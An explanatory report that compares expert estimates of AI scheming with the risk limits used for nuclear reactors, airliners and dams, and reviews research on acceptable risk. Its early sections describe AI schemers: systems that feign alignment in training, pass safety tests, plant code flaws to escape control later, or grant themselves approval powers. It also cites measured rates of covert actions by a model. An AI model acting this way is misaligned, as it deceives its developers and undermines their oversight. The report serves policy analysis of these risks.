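# Scheming estimates and the risk limits of nuclear power, aviation and dam safety

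## What is being compared, and what is the argument?

An AI system is scheming if it pretends to share its developers' aims during training and testing so that it can pursue its own goals later. Some researchers put the probability that advanced AI systems will scheme at 10 to 30 percent. The limits on the probability of catastrophic failure in nuclear power, aviation and dam safety are far lower. Since at least 2023, writers on AI have compared these two kinds of figures to argue that AI developers are taking a risk that no other industry could take.

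The comparison reached a wide public in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (the effort to give AI systems the aims their developers intend), backed him and put the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10 percent. In *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still does not know how to make it safe. Axios wrote that almost nobody would accept such odds from a plane, a drug or a reactor, but that inside an AI laboratory "10 percent" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

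*You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023), published in the New York Times, gave an older version of the comparison. It asked whether you would board a plane if half the engineers who built it gave it a 10 percent chance of crashing. That version lets the passenger decide. The Boeing version is closer to the situation with AI, because the dangerous aircraft does not exist yet, the manufacturer is still free not to build it, and most of the people at risk will never get to choose whether to board.

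Hubinger's figure is for extinction from AI by any route, which could include people using AI to make biological weapons, with no scheming involved. The 10 to 30 percent estimates are for scheming alone, and a system can scheme without causing a catastrophe. For AI, a catastrophe means human extinction or a permanent and violent loss of human control. Popular versions of the argument tend to treat the two figures as the same.

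### Scheming

Carlsmith (2023) examined the idea in *Scheming AIs*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Among systems that pretend to be better aligned than they are, some understand how their training works and aim at whatever earns a good score. Carlsmith reserved the word "schemers" for the ones that do so in order to gain power later, for themselves or for other AI systems. In a talk on the report, he compared systems that aim at a good score to employees facing performance reviews. An employee who loves good reviews and one who wants the money and status they bring, to use for ends of her own, will have files that look the same.

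Carlsmith's illustrations can be combined into a short scenario. A company trains a system to do scientific work, and during training the system acquires a drive, with no time limit, to gather information. It realizes that it is in training and that its trainers would alter this drive if they noticed it. So it behaves as a helpful scientist would, scores well and passes its safety tests. The company then has it write internal software. Where it judges that nobody will check, it occasionally leaves a flaw in the code that it could later use to escape the company's control, and its record stays excellent until it uses one.

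Good behaviour in tests is little evidence that an AI system is not scheming. Carlsmith contrasted scheming with a simpler failure, in which trainers reward a system for collecting gold coins and it learns to pursue anything gold. The trainers can expose this mistake by putting gold stars within easier reach than the coins. A schemer would recognise the test and take the coins. Carlsmith thought traps and tempting offers might still catch a schemer, but only with much more work. Power station equipment does not pose this problem, because a crack in a turbine blade is there whether or not anyone is inspecting it.

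Other researchers use the word more loosely. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which looks for incidents outside the laboratory, defines scheming as covert misalignment, the hidden pursuit of goals that differ from those of the developer or user, with no reference to training. *SchemeArena* (2026), a set of stress tests for AI agents, gives a similarly broad example in its guidelines for human annotators, in which an agent proposes a new "Security Officer" role that must approve every change to a system, then assigns the role to itself. This report uses the word in its narrow sense of pretence during training and testing for the sake of later goals, which some authors also call deceptive alignment.

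The looser usage has produced percentages that are easy to mistake for the experts' estimates. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), written with the testing organisation Apollo Research, reported that one model, o3, took covert actions in 13 percent of tests, meaning that it deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to the task. A special form of training reportedly cut the rate to 0.4 percent. The 13 percent is how often one existing model did this in situations that researchers had built to provoke it, not an estimate of the chance that a future system will be a schemer.

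### Credence, risk limit and tolerable risk

The experts' estimates are credences, which are degrees of belief stated as probabilities. A credence need not rest on a count of past cases, and for scheming there is no such count, because nobody has trained a large number of systems more capable than people and found out how many were schemers. Carlsmith called his figure a "subjective probability" and a rough attempt to quantify his view. He put it at about 25 percent in the 2023 report and about 20 percent in a talk a few months later, where he said he did not think the exact number mattered much.

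A risk limit, often called a risk threshold in the literature, is a stated probability of harm above which an activity needs more protection or becomes unacceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives one possible form for AI, in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. A usable limit has to specify the harm, the probability and usually a period of time.

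Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, developed the idea of tolerable risk for general readers in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992). There, tolerating a risk means living with it for some benefit, confident that someone is controlling it properly, while keeping it under review and reducing it where possible. Accepting a risk means taking it more or less as it is. People accept the chance of death by lightning, about one in ten million a year by the regulator's figures, and do little about it. They tolerate the risk of road traffic, which killed more than 5,000 people a year in Britain at the time, and so keep driving but also want speed limits.

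HSE derived its tests for industrial risk from this. The regulator must refuse a risk that is too great or whose outcome is too bad, while a small enough risk needs no further precaution. Anything in between is tolerable only if the operator has brought it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), taking into account the benefits of the activity and the cost of reducing the risk further. Under this scheme, a person who says that AI is "too risky" may mean either that regulators should refuse it or that it may go ahead but its developers owe the public much more protection.

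### The argument in steps

With these terms the comparison becomes an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some experts put the probability that advanced AI systems will scheme at 10 percent or more, and a sufficiently powerful scheming system could cause a catastrophe.
2. Nuclear power, aviation and dam safety refuse far smaller probabilities of far smaller harms.
3. The same standard should apply to AI.
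4. Therefore AI development, as companies now conduct it, carries an unacceptable risk.

The argument is forceful because the risks differ so much. If a small chance of a small disaster is too much, a large chance of the largest disaster must be too. That follows as long as the cases differ only in probability and severity, and most objections to the argument are that they differ in some other way.

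Premise 1 is a statement about what some people believe, and those beliefs vary widely, at least about catastrophe from AI in general. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy as putting the chance of catastrophe at 99.99 percent, while Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, regards every such figure as a wild guess and catastrophe as much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Moving from "some experts believe" to "the risk is" requires giving real weight to the worried experts' credences. Scheming also might not lead to catastrophe, because a schemer might be too weak to escape, and the stronger systems that come after it might not share its goals. The chance of a catastrophe caused by scheming is therefore lower than the chance of scheming, but premise 1 doesn't specify by how much.

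Premise 2 is the easiest to check, because regulators write their limits down. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year counts as unacceptable.

Most of the disagreement is about premise 3, which is a claim about what ought to happen, and "the same standard" is ambiguous. It could mean the same number, so that a probability too high for a reactor is also too high for an AI system. It could also mean the same way of deciding, in which someone estimates the risk, states a limit and holds the operator to it. HSE took the second view of its nuclear work. It noted that regulators were applying its approach to other major industrial hazards, but warned that this did not mean applying precisely the same limits, because some risks are more readily tolerable than others. It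 thought regulators still needed to be clear what the risks are and within what limits to regulate them. An advocate of the AI comparison can therefore cite the nuclear regulator much more safely for the method than for the number, but the conclusion in step 4 needs the number, or something near it.

### Three conclusions people draw

Some people conclude that companies should stop building. The campaign group ControlAI, in *Superintelligent AI*, calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and the American senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on it. But the argument, if it succeeds, shows only that developers should not proceed as they are now doing. When a regulator refuses a reactor design, the designers may come back with a better one. To justify a lasting prohibition, one must also show that nobody can bring the risk down far enough and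 that stopping would not make matters worse. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control lends the first claim some support, though the lack of a plan today does not show that none is possible. Carlsmith's estimate is also for systems only somewhat better than people, which a ban on superintelligence alone would leave legal.

A more modest conclusion, which relies least on the premises, is that developers should spend much more on safety. Someone who thinks the experts' estimates are ten times too high, and sees no reason to hold AI to a reactor's risk limit, can still agree that the risk is well above the level at which precautions may stop. Under the ALARP rule, that is enough to require further reduction wherever the cost is reasonable. Carlsmith drew a similar lesson from his own estimate, arguing that scheming was plausible and frightening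 enough to deserve far more research. But more spending may not reliably improve safety. OpenAI's cut from 13 percent to 0.4 percent looks like a large improvement for the money, though OpenAI itself cautioned that a model that had stopped scheming would look the same from outside as one that had learned to hide it better. The premises also don't include a figure for how much spending would be enough, and they allow development to continue at full speed in the meantime.

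Other people conclude that the burden of proof should fall on developers. One is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has also compared AI's risk with the failure limits of European nuclear plants (Mint, *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit*, 2026). In an interview for NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he argued that slowing down is like driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He wants a barrier that a system crosses only when its developer has demonstrated that it is safe, as aircraft makers must before their planes carry passengers. *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's former safety lead has similarly asked for releases with "layers of redundancy" and slow, careful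 planning.

This conclusion hardly depends on premise 1. An aviation authority demands evidence that a new aircraft is safe without first believing that it will probably crash, so a reader who distrusts every expert credence can still hold that developers should have to show that their models are safe. The conclusion does depend on premise 3, read as a claim about method. Developers may not be able to meet this demand. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that developers make a safety case, a structured argument that the risk falls below an acceptable level, before passing each of a series of set points. It also acknowledges that full safety cases were not yet possible for models much more advanced than those of 2025. For such models, a strict burden of proof would work as a ban, at least until the science improved, and a developer and someone who wants a ban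 might end up arguing over the same rule. Scheming makes the burden harder to meet, because a scheming model would also produce clean test results.

### Where the comparison may fail

Five objections remain, and each is that AI differs from the industrial cases in some important way. First, the figures come in different units. Hubinger's covers a decade and Carlsmith's a type of system, while industrial limits commonly apply to a year of operation. Second, they may be different kinds of probability. Engineers can calculate a reactor's figure from the failure rates of its parts, but *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) points out that AI systems have no components that anyone can evaluate separately. Third, the benefits of AI may be far larger than those of a power station. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a 25 percent chance that things go "really,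 really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they go really well, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'*. Fourth, competition may defeat restraint, since a company that holds back could simply fall behind less careful rivals. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that the companies have responded to this dilemma by going "full speed ahead". Fifth, there may be no safe alternative. A passenger who distrusts the new Boeing can fly in an older aircraft with a long record, but nobody has a proven safe version of advanced AI, and going without it has its own drawbacks and dangers.

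## What limits do nuclear power, aviation and dam safety set?

The argument's second premise was that nuclear power, aviation and dam safety refuse far smaller probabilities of far smaller harms. The official documents support this on the size of the probabilities, which range from one in 10,000 a year down to one in a billion an hour. But "refuse" is harder to defend, because most of the figures are goals or aids to an engineer's judgment, and an operator who misses one does not automatically have to stop. The figures also refer to different events, so one in 10,000 a year may be the chance of a damaged reactor core, a burst dam or a particular person's death, depending on the document.

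### American reactors

American law sets no numerical limit on the risk of reactor accidents. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires "adequate protection" of public health and safety but does not define it. For the next two decades, engineers could not calculate how likely a serious accident was. Instead, they imagined severe accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about each, and put several independent barriers between the fuel and the public. According to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 2025, a method for calculating the risk of the common type of reactor, which is cooled by ordinary water, first appeared in October 1975.

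Earlier, in 1973, staff at the NRC's predecessor had suggested that a serious accident, meaning one that exposed people to more than a set dose of radiation, should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. In 1976 the expert committee that advises the NRC on reactor safety proposed the same limit for a considerably worse accident, one about as harmful as the crash of a mid-sized airliner.

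After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the committee urged the NRC to adopt formal goals. The NRC issued a trial version in 1983 and a final policy in 1986, which it has not revised since. In words, the policy has two aims. People near a plant should bear no significant additional risk to life and health, and the risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of other viable ways of generating electricity. Two numerical objectives go with these aims:

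- For an average person living within a mile of the site boundary, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of prompt death from all the other accidents that Americans generally face.
- For the population within 10 miles, the risk of dying of cancer because of the plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of the cancer risk from all other causes.

Industry guidance for new kinds of reactor, which the NRC has endorsed, converts these percentages to limits of 5 in 10 million a year for prompt death and 2 in a million a year for death from cancer. These limits imply that an average American has about one chance in 2,000 each year of dying in an accident and one in 500 of dying of cancer. Both objectives limit the risk that one plant adds for one person, so the limits are the same whether 200 or 20,000 people live nearby.

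A risk of 5 in 10 million a year is too small to confirm by counting deaths among a plant's neighbours, so the NRC works mainly with events that come earlier in an accident. For core damage, in which cooling fails and the fuel may melt, it uses a benchmark of one in 10,000 per reactor per year. For a large early release, in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before people nearby have had time to leave, the guideline is one in 100,000. This tenfold difference fits the advisory committee's view that the containment building should hold in at least nine out of ten core-damage accidents. If a plant has a large early release once in 100,000 years, an average neighbour's risk stays below 5 in 10 million a year as long as her chance of dying in such a release is below one in 20.

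The 1986 policy also proposed a limit of one in a million per reactor per year for a large release of any kind, but it did not define "large". NRC staff spent several years looking for a definition and concluded that any definition would make this guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was meant to serve. In 1993 the Commission agreed to end the work. The guideline is still in the policy statement, but the staff now use the figures for core damage and large early release instead.

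Plants do not have to meet any of these figures to hold a licence. In 1990 the Commission said that risk calculations were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards, and that the staff should use the goals to judge whether the regulations as a whole were strict enough. The NRC has described the 1986 statement as "not a regulation", although it influenced many later decisions. A plant with an estimated core-damage risk above one in 10,000 can keep running if it complies with the regulations. But if its owner uses a risk calculation to support a request to change the terms of its licence, the NRC expects the change not to raise the risk.

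The goals cover deaths but not contaminated land, although NRC staff pointed out in 1997 that Chernobyl had shown contamination to be a major harm to society, and the question came up again after the Fukushima accident in 2011. They also do not cover workers at the plant. The 1983 trial version excluded sabotage because nobody had a basis for measuring that risk. This exclusion matters for the comparison with AI because a scheming system would be more like a saboteur than a pump that wears out.

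### British reactors

Britain's best-known boundaries for nuclear risk apply to the yearly chance that a plant kills a given member of the public. In the scheme of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), a risk above one in 10,000 is unacceptable, and a risk between that and one in a million must be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which has since taken over HSE's nuclear work, calls an upper boundary a "basic safety level" and a lower one a "basic safety objective".

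The boundaries guide ONR's inspectors and do not bind operators directly. The inspectors work from ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), revised in 2020. The draft of a new edition, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), explains what does bind operators in law. They need a licence, which requires an adequate safety case, and a 1974 act obliges employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Inspectors should put an overall balance of safety ahead of rigidly satisfying each principle. The draft also allows them to concentrate on the hazard itself where the hazard is high or knowledge of the risk is uncertain, and both conditions would apply to advanced AI.

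The American and British uses of "one in 10,000" are easy to confuse. The American figure is the annual chance that a reactor damages its core, an accident most neighbours would survive, while the British one is the upper boundary for a person's annual risk of death. On the NRC's figures, a reactor could damage its core once in 10,000 years and still leave an average neighbour's annual risk of prompt death at 5 in 10 million. That is 200 times lower than the British upper boundary and half the lower boundary of one in a million. The two countries are closer than this suggests, because the American 5 in 10 million is a goal, and its nearest British counterpart is the lower boundary.

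### Airliners

Aviation has the smallest figure, one in a billion per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires that any catastrophic failure condition in a large airliner be "extremely improbable", and that no single failure cause one. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) puts a number on "extremely improbable", but it is guidance that describes one acceptable way to comply and is not legally binding. A failure condition is a state of the whole aircraft, not a broken part. *Understanding 'one in a billion' in aircraft system safety assessments* (Vincent, 2021) gives two examples, an unrecoverable loss of control and the loss of all cockpit displays while the crew is flying on instruments. A failure condition is catastrophic if it would kill multiple people, normally with the loss of the aircraft.

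The FAA allows less serious failures to happen more often, and the limit rises a hundredfold with each step down in severity. A failure that causes passengers some discomfort may occur up to about once in 1,000 flight hours. The limit is one in 100,000 for a failure that significantly reduces the safety margin, one in 10 million for one that seriously injures or kills a small number of people, and one in a billion for a catastrophic one. The FAA treats these limits as orders of magnitude, so a design can still pass with a calculated catastrophic failure rate of three in a billion.

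The figure goes back to Concorde. In the FAA's account, British aviation regulators reached it in three steps:

1. In the 1960s they took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours.
2. They roughly estimated that 10 percent of those accidents came from hazards in the design of aircraft systems. Systems should therefore cause less than one severe accident per 10 million hours.
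3. To prove that a design met this target, a manufacturer would have had to add up the probabilities of every catastrophic failure condition on the aircraft, which turned out to be onerous. The regulators assumed instead that an aircraft has no more than 100 such conditions and gave each an equal share. One in 10 million divided by 100 is one in a billion per flight hour.

The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982 and has kept its values since. Vincent's account of the derivation starts instead from a worldwide rate of about four accidents per million hours in the 1970s. Ten percent of that is four per 10 million hours, and he says the objective was lowered to one per 10 million to improve safety. The two accounts agree on the later steps. In both, the regulators began with the accident record of existing aircraft, estimated what share of it was due to systems, and used round numbers throughout.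 An aircraft with 500 catastrophic conditions, each exactly at the limit, would have five times the overall target rate, and one with 20 would have a fifth of it.

Nobody can test a system for a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years, so engineers reach such figures by multiplying the probabilities of separate failures. Suppose a control system fails once in a million hours, and its backup fails once in 100,000 hours without anyone noticing. If mechanics check the backup every 100 hours, the chance that it has already failed when the crew needs it is at most about one in 1,000, and the chance of losing both systems is about one in a billion per hour. If they check it only every 10,000 hours, the chance that the backup has failed could be nearly one in ten, and the chance of losing both rises to about one in 10 million per hour, a hundred times higher. This is why the FAA wants manufacturers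 to eliminate hidden failures where they can and to limit how long the rest may last. One test it accepts is that the chance of a hidden failure being present is no more than one in 1,000.

The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent, and the FAA does not accept the result on its own. A design with a calculated probability of one in a billion still does not meet the limit if experience shows that the condition can happen.

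The limit also covers only part of what can go wrong on a flight. Separate rules deal with engines that burst and throw out debris. The FAA does not ask for probabilities of pilot error because it does not think anyone can yet estimate them usefully. It also states that its values are not goals or expectations for the accident rate. Even from aircraft systems alone, the risk of a flight is much larger than one in a billion. If an aircraft had 100 catastrophic conditions, each at the limit, a ten-hour flight would carry a one-in-a-million chance of disaster from its systems. Comparing a 10 percent estimate for AI with "one in a billion" means comparing it with one hour's risk from one type of fault.

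### Dams

The Bureau of Reclamation, a US federal agency, is responsible for 360 dams and dikes in the western states whose failure would put people or property in serious danger. It owns the dams, so it has to meet the limits it sets. Its *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022) measure risk by the annual probability that a dam fails (the "annualized failure probability") and the average number of deaths per year it is expected to cause (the "annualized life loss").

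To estimate the first measure, a team of engineers writes out each way the dam might fail as a chain of events, then multiplies the probabilities along the chain. Suppose, for example, that a flood of a size that comes once in 1,000 years has a one-in-ten chance of starting to wear a channel through the dam, and that there is a one-in-five chance that nobody stops the erosion in time. The annual probability of failure by this route is 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one in 50,000. If the resulting flood would kill 50 people, the route contributes 50 ÷ 50,000 = 0.001 deaths a year. Suppose that an earthquake could also destroy the dam, with an annual probability of one in 200,000, and would kill 300 people because there would be less warning. This route contributes 0.0015 deaths a year. Adding the two routes gives a total failure probability of one in 40,000 a year and an annualized life loss of 0.0025.

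Whether that is too much depends on a chart with the annual probability of failure on the vertical axis and the number of deaths on the horizontal axis. This is a societal risk curve, also called an f-N chart, on which the permitted frequency falls as deaths rise. The idea is at least as old as 1967, when F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority proposed judging reactors by how often accidents of a given size may happen, with size measured by the amount of radioactive iodine that escapes. The Bureau's line has three parts. It runs flat at one in 10,000 for failures that would kill up to 10 people. From 10 to 1,000 deaths it slopes downwards, so that ten times as many deaths require a tenth of the probability. Beyond 1,000 deaths it runs flat again at one in a million. A few points along the line show how to read it:

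| Deaths if the dam fails | Annual failure probability on the line | Average deaths per year at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0005 |
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 |

The invented dam passes on the flat part of the line, because one in 40,000 is well below one in 10,000. It fails on the sloping part, where the limit is an average of 0.001 deaths a year and the dam's average is 0.0025.

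Along the middle part of the line, a death counts the same whether it happens alone or with 999 others. A rule that gave special weight to large disasters would need a steeper line. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee proposed giving slightly more weight to early deaths in rare, large accidents than to the same number of deaths in small ones, but the 1986 policy has no societal limit of that kind. The Bureau does not think the exact slope matters much, as long as dams that could kill many people have to meet a higher standard.

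The flat stretch of the line matters more for AI. The line stops getting stricter at 1,000 deaths, because beyond that point the Bureau would spend money on very unlikely failures ahead of likelier ones that are easier to fix. A dam that threatened 10,000 people could therefore sit on the line with ten times the expected deaths of one that threatened 1,000. The Bureau compensates by expecting more effort on practicable improvements the more deaths a dam's failure would cause. Extending the line to human extinction requires choosing whether it should slope downward again or stay flat, and the Bureau's chart supports only keeping it flat.

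The Bureau explains the top of the line, one in 10,000, by comparing it with ordinary mortality. In 2019 about 2.85 million of 328 million US residents died, an average risk of about 0.009. That is 90 times the limit, so living below a dam close to the line adds little to the average person's risk. The added risk would usually be even smaller, since not everyone in the path of a flood dies.

Like the NRC's goals, the line does not settle a case alone. The Bureau considers the justification for acting to grow above the line, but a written safety case can recommend leaving a dam above it as it is, or working on one below it. The Bureau warns that its guidelines are "merely lines on a drawing" when taken out of context. It also says it makes no broader claim about what level of risk society is or should be willing to accept in exchange for benefits, so citing its chart as evidence of what society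 tolerates goes further than the Bureau does.

The Bureau gives the chart little weight while it is rebuilding a dam. Construction risks are temporary and hard to express per year, and many are voluntary, because the engineers can choose another method or temporarily give up some of the reservoir's benefits. During this work, an estimate below the line does not show that the precautions are good enough, and the Bureau's rule is to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable. Training a new AI model is arguably more like rebuilding a dam than running a finished one.

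### From one unit to a whole industry

Each of these limits applies to one unit (a reactor, a failure condition or a dam). None of them limits the number of units, so the total risk grows with the size of the industry even if every operator complies.

The world has roughly 440 power reactors. If each ran exactly at the NRC's benchmark for core damage, one in 10,000 a year, the expected number of core-damage accidents would be 0.044 a year, or about one every 23 years. The chance of at least one in 40 years would be about 83 percent, assuming that the reactors fail independently. The benchmark applies only to American reactors, and many plants have lower estimated risks, so these figures illustrate what the limit would permit and are not a forecast. With twice as many reactors, the same limit would permit an accident about every 11 years, and regulators would have to halve the limit per reactor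 to keep the world's total the same. American utilities and the manufacturer General Electric voluntarily adopted a stricter design goal of one in 100,000 for new reactors. At that rate, 440 reactors would average one core-damage accident every 227 years. The Commission applauded the goal but declined to make it a requirement.

The same holds for aircraft. If airlines fly 10 million hours a year and every aircraft just meets the target of one systems disaster per 10 million hours, they should expect one such disaster a year. At 30 million hours they should expect three, although no aircraft has become less safe. For dams, 360 separate facilities, each with a one in 10,000 chance of failing in a given year, would have a failure about every 28 years. The Bureau of Reclamation counts a main dam and the dikes around the same reservoir as a single facility, so the real number of units is smaller.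 But it does not add up the risks that separate facilities pose to the same place. A city where two rivers meet, with an equally risky dam on each, faces twice the risk from either dam alone.

A limit per unit is still useful when the damage from each failure stays local, because a person's risk then depends mainly on the nearest plant. It is much less useful when a single failure could harm everyone, as human extinction caused by AI would. Each person's risk would then be the total across all developers and systems, so an AI limit modelled on these industries would have to cover that total as well as each system.

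The table gives the limits with their units and the harm that each concerns.

| Body | Harm or event | Limit | Unit | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | Prompt death of an average person within 1 mile | 0.1 percent of other accident risk, about 5 in 10 million | Per plant per year | Policy goal |
| NRC | Cancer death in the population within 10 miles | 0.1 percent of other cancer risk, about 2 in a million | Per plant per year | Policy goal |
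| NRC | Core damage | 1 in 10,000 | Per reactor per year | Benchmark |
| NRC | Large early release of radioactive material | 1 in 100,000 | Per reactor per year | Guideline for judging licence changes |
| ONR | Death of a given member of the public | 1 in 10,000 (upper) and 1 in a million (lower), as usually quoted | Per person per year | Guidance to inspectors; the legal duty is ALARP |
| FAA | One catastrophic failure condition | 1 in a billion | Per flight hour | Guidance on a binding rule that has no number |
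| British regulators, for Concorde | All catastrophic system failures together | 1 in 10 million | Per flight hour | Basis for the FAA's figure |
| Bureau of Reclamation | Dam failure that kills up to 10 people | 1 in 10,000 | Per facility per year | Guideline for action |
| Bureau of Reclamation | Dam failure that kills 10 to 1,000 people | 0.001 deaths on average | Per facility per year | Guideline for action |
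| Bureau of Reclamation | Dam failure that kills more than 1,000 people | 1 in a million | Per facility per year | Guideline for action |

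## Why do these industries accept so little risk?

Whether the limits are a fair benchmark for AI depends on why regulators set them so low. Regulators and researchers have offered five main reasons, and each applies only under certain conditions. Some conditions concern whether the people exposed agreed to the risk and whether anyone could have refused on their behalf. Others concern who benefits and whether society can recover after an accident. Dams and reactors meet most of these conditions at least roughly, and advanced AI meets fewer.

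### A small addition to ordinary risks

The simplest reason is that an industry should not add noticeably to the dangers people already face. The NRC's 0.1 percent goals follow this principle, and so does the Bureau of Reclamation when it compares its line for dams with ordinary mortality. In *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), which extended the British nuclear approach to other workplace hazards, HSE put the background risk of death at about one in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime. An extra one in a million is tiny beside that. But the background risk varies greatly with age. In 1992, HSE put a British man's chance of dying within the year at about one in 1,100 at age 20 and one in 65 at age 60. An extra risk of one in 10,000 a year, HSE's upper boundary for the public, would raise the younger man's risk by about 11 percent and the older man's by less than 1 percent.

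Regulators also have a reason not to set the limits lower. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Governance and Guidelines* (2019), each tenfold cut in the risk from a dam costs far more than the last, and at some point the improvement no longer matters. The Bureau's limit of one in 10,000 is demanding but close to what dams already achieve. An analysis from the mid-1980s found about 1.4 failures for every 10,000 years of dam operation in the United States, and later studies found about 0.8 among dams that had survived their first five years.

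One criticism is that a small risk can still be unjustified. Someone who lives below a dam may never have agreed to it, and a hundred industries could each call their own share negligible. HSE replies that people tolerate such risks for the sake of benefits, and that some of these activities make life safer overall. Electricity kills about one person in a million each year, but it saves many more by providing light, heat and power for life-support machines. This defence works well for electricity because the people at risk are the people who use it.

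A limit on individual risk works less well for a harm that would reach everyone at once, because the limit is the same whether people would die separately or all together. If each of 8 billion people independently faced an extra one-in-a-million risk of death each year, about 8,000 more people would die annually and the rest would survive. A one-in-a-million annual chance of human extinction would pose the same risk to each person and cause the same number of deaths on average, but if it happened, no one would survive.

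One alternative is to compare similar risks, as the NRC does when it compares prompt deaths with prompt deaths and cancers with cancers. The background for extinction would be other possible causes of extinction, which are much less likely than an individual's death. Broad and Metz (2026) report in *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process that?* that the Oxford researcher Toby Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe from a pandemic at one in 30 over 100 years. A limit of 0.1 percent of that would be one in 30,000 a century, or about one in 3 million a year. NASA puts the danger from asteroids this century at essentially zero, so a limit based on asteroids would be even stricter. Ord's figure is a degree of belief, so this calculation only roughly shows how much the choice of background matters.

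### The risks people already take

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, an American engineer, tried to infer the acceptable level of risk from historical accident statistics. He reasoned that a society's behaviour shows what it will accept, so these statistics should reveal how it balances risk against benefit. Economists call this approach revealed preferences. Starr assumed that national accident records show consistent patterns in the deaths that accompany technology, and that these patterns last long enough to help predict what people will accept in future. Otway and Cohen (1975) quote both assumptions from his paper in *Revealed Preferences*.

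Starr estimated the risk of death and the benefit in money for a number of activities, some voluntary and some involuntary, and plotted one against the other. He also compared miners' wages with their accident rates. Three results stood out:

- The public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones.
- The acceptable risk rose with roughly the third power of the benefit, so that doubling the benefit would make people accept eight times the risk.
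- The risk of death from disease seemed to serve as a yardstick. As car travel spread to most of the population, its risk fell to slightly below that level.

The result about voluntary risk fits everyday behaviour. By HSE's figures, someone who climbs rocks alone for five hours every weekend has about a one in 100 chance of dying from it each year, which is 100 times the highest risk HSE would tolerate for a neighbour of a factory. The climber enjoys climbing, knows roughly what might happen and can stop, while the neighbour can do little to avoid the risk except move house.

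Otway and Cohen repeated Starr's analysis with his own data and found that the results depended heavily on how he had handled them. Miners earn a basic wage even when their work is safe, so Otway and Cohen subtracted about $2 an hour for ordinary labour. The risk miners accepted was then roughly proportional to the remaining wage, not to its third power. For voluntary activities, the best fit was that acceptable risk rose with the 1.8 power of the benefit. For involuntary activities, Starr had only four data points, and he had never worked out a benefit for one of them, natural hazards. The other three gave a sixth power. Doubling the benefit would therefore multiply the acceptable risk by about 3.5 for voluntary activities and by 64 for involuntary ones. The two curves also crossed, so the thousandfold gap between voluntary and involuntary risks was speculative. Even the benefit of electricity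 was uncertain. Starr had put it at about $1,000 a year for each American, while another method that Otway and Cohen thought reasonable gave about $100.

Starr had already answered some of these objections in January 1970, when he was dean of engineering at UCLA, in a letter to the biologist Joshua Lederberg, who had criticised the study in a newspaper column. He said he had meant to describe the balance society had struck, not to advocate it, that the analysis was approximate and exploratory, and that the distinction between voluntary and involuntary exposure was a principal point. Otway and Cohen agreed that personal control and the chance to avoid a risk matter to people. Their criticism therefore discredits the size of the effect Starr found but not its direction, so his study does not justify multiplying or dividing an AI limit by 1,000.

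Starr's letter gave another reason for the low risks in heavy industry. He thought the need to protect a large investment might often lead to stricter safety measures than the public would demand. A utility that wrecks a reactor loses its investment even if nobody outside the plant is hurt. An AI developer whose model misbehaves can often withdraw it and train another, so it probably has less financial reason to avoid smaller failures.

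The deeper problem with Starr's method is that past behaviour is weak evidence of consent. People may have put up with a risk because they didn't know about it or couldn't stop it. The method also needs a record of accidents that society survived, so it cannot produce a figure for human extinction.

### The risks people say they would accept

In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, with Paul Slovic and other colleagues, surveyed 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, about 30 activities and technologies. The participants gave numbers for how risky each one was, how much benefit it brought and how much risk would be acceptable. They also rated the risks on nine qualities. Psychologists call this a psychometric method because it turns attitudes into measurements.

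The results are evidence against the idea that existing risks are at the levels society wants. Participants saw little systematic relationship between the existing risks of the 30 items and their benefits, and they generally thought those risks were too high. But the level of risk they said they would accept tended to be higher for more beneficial items.

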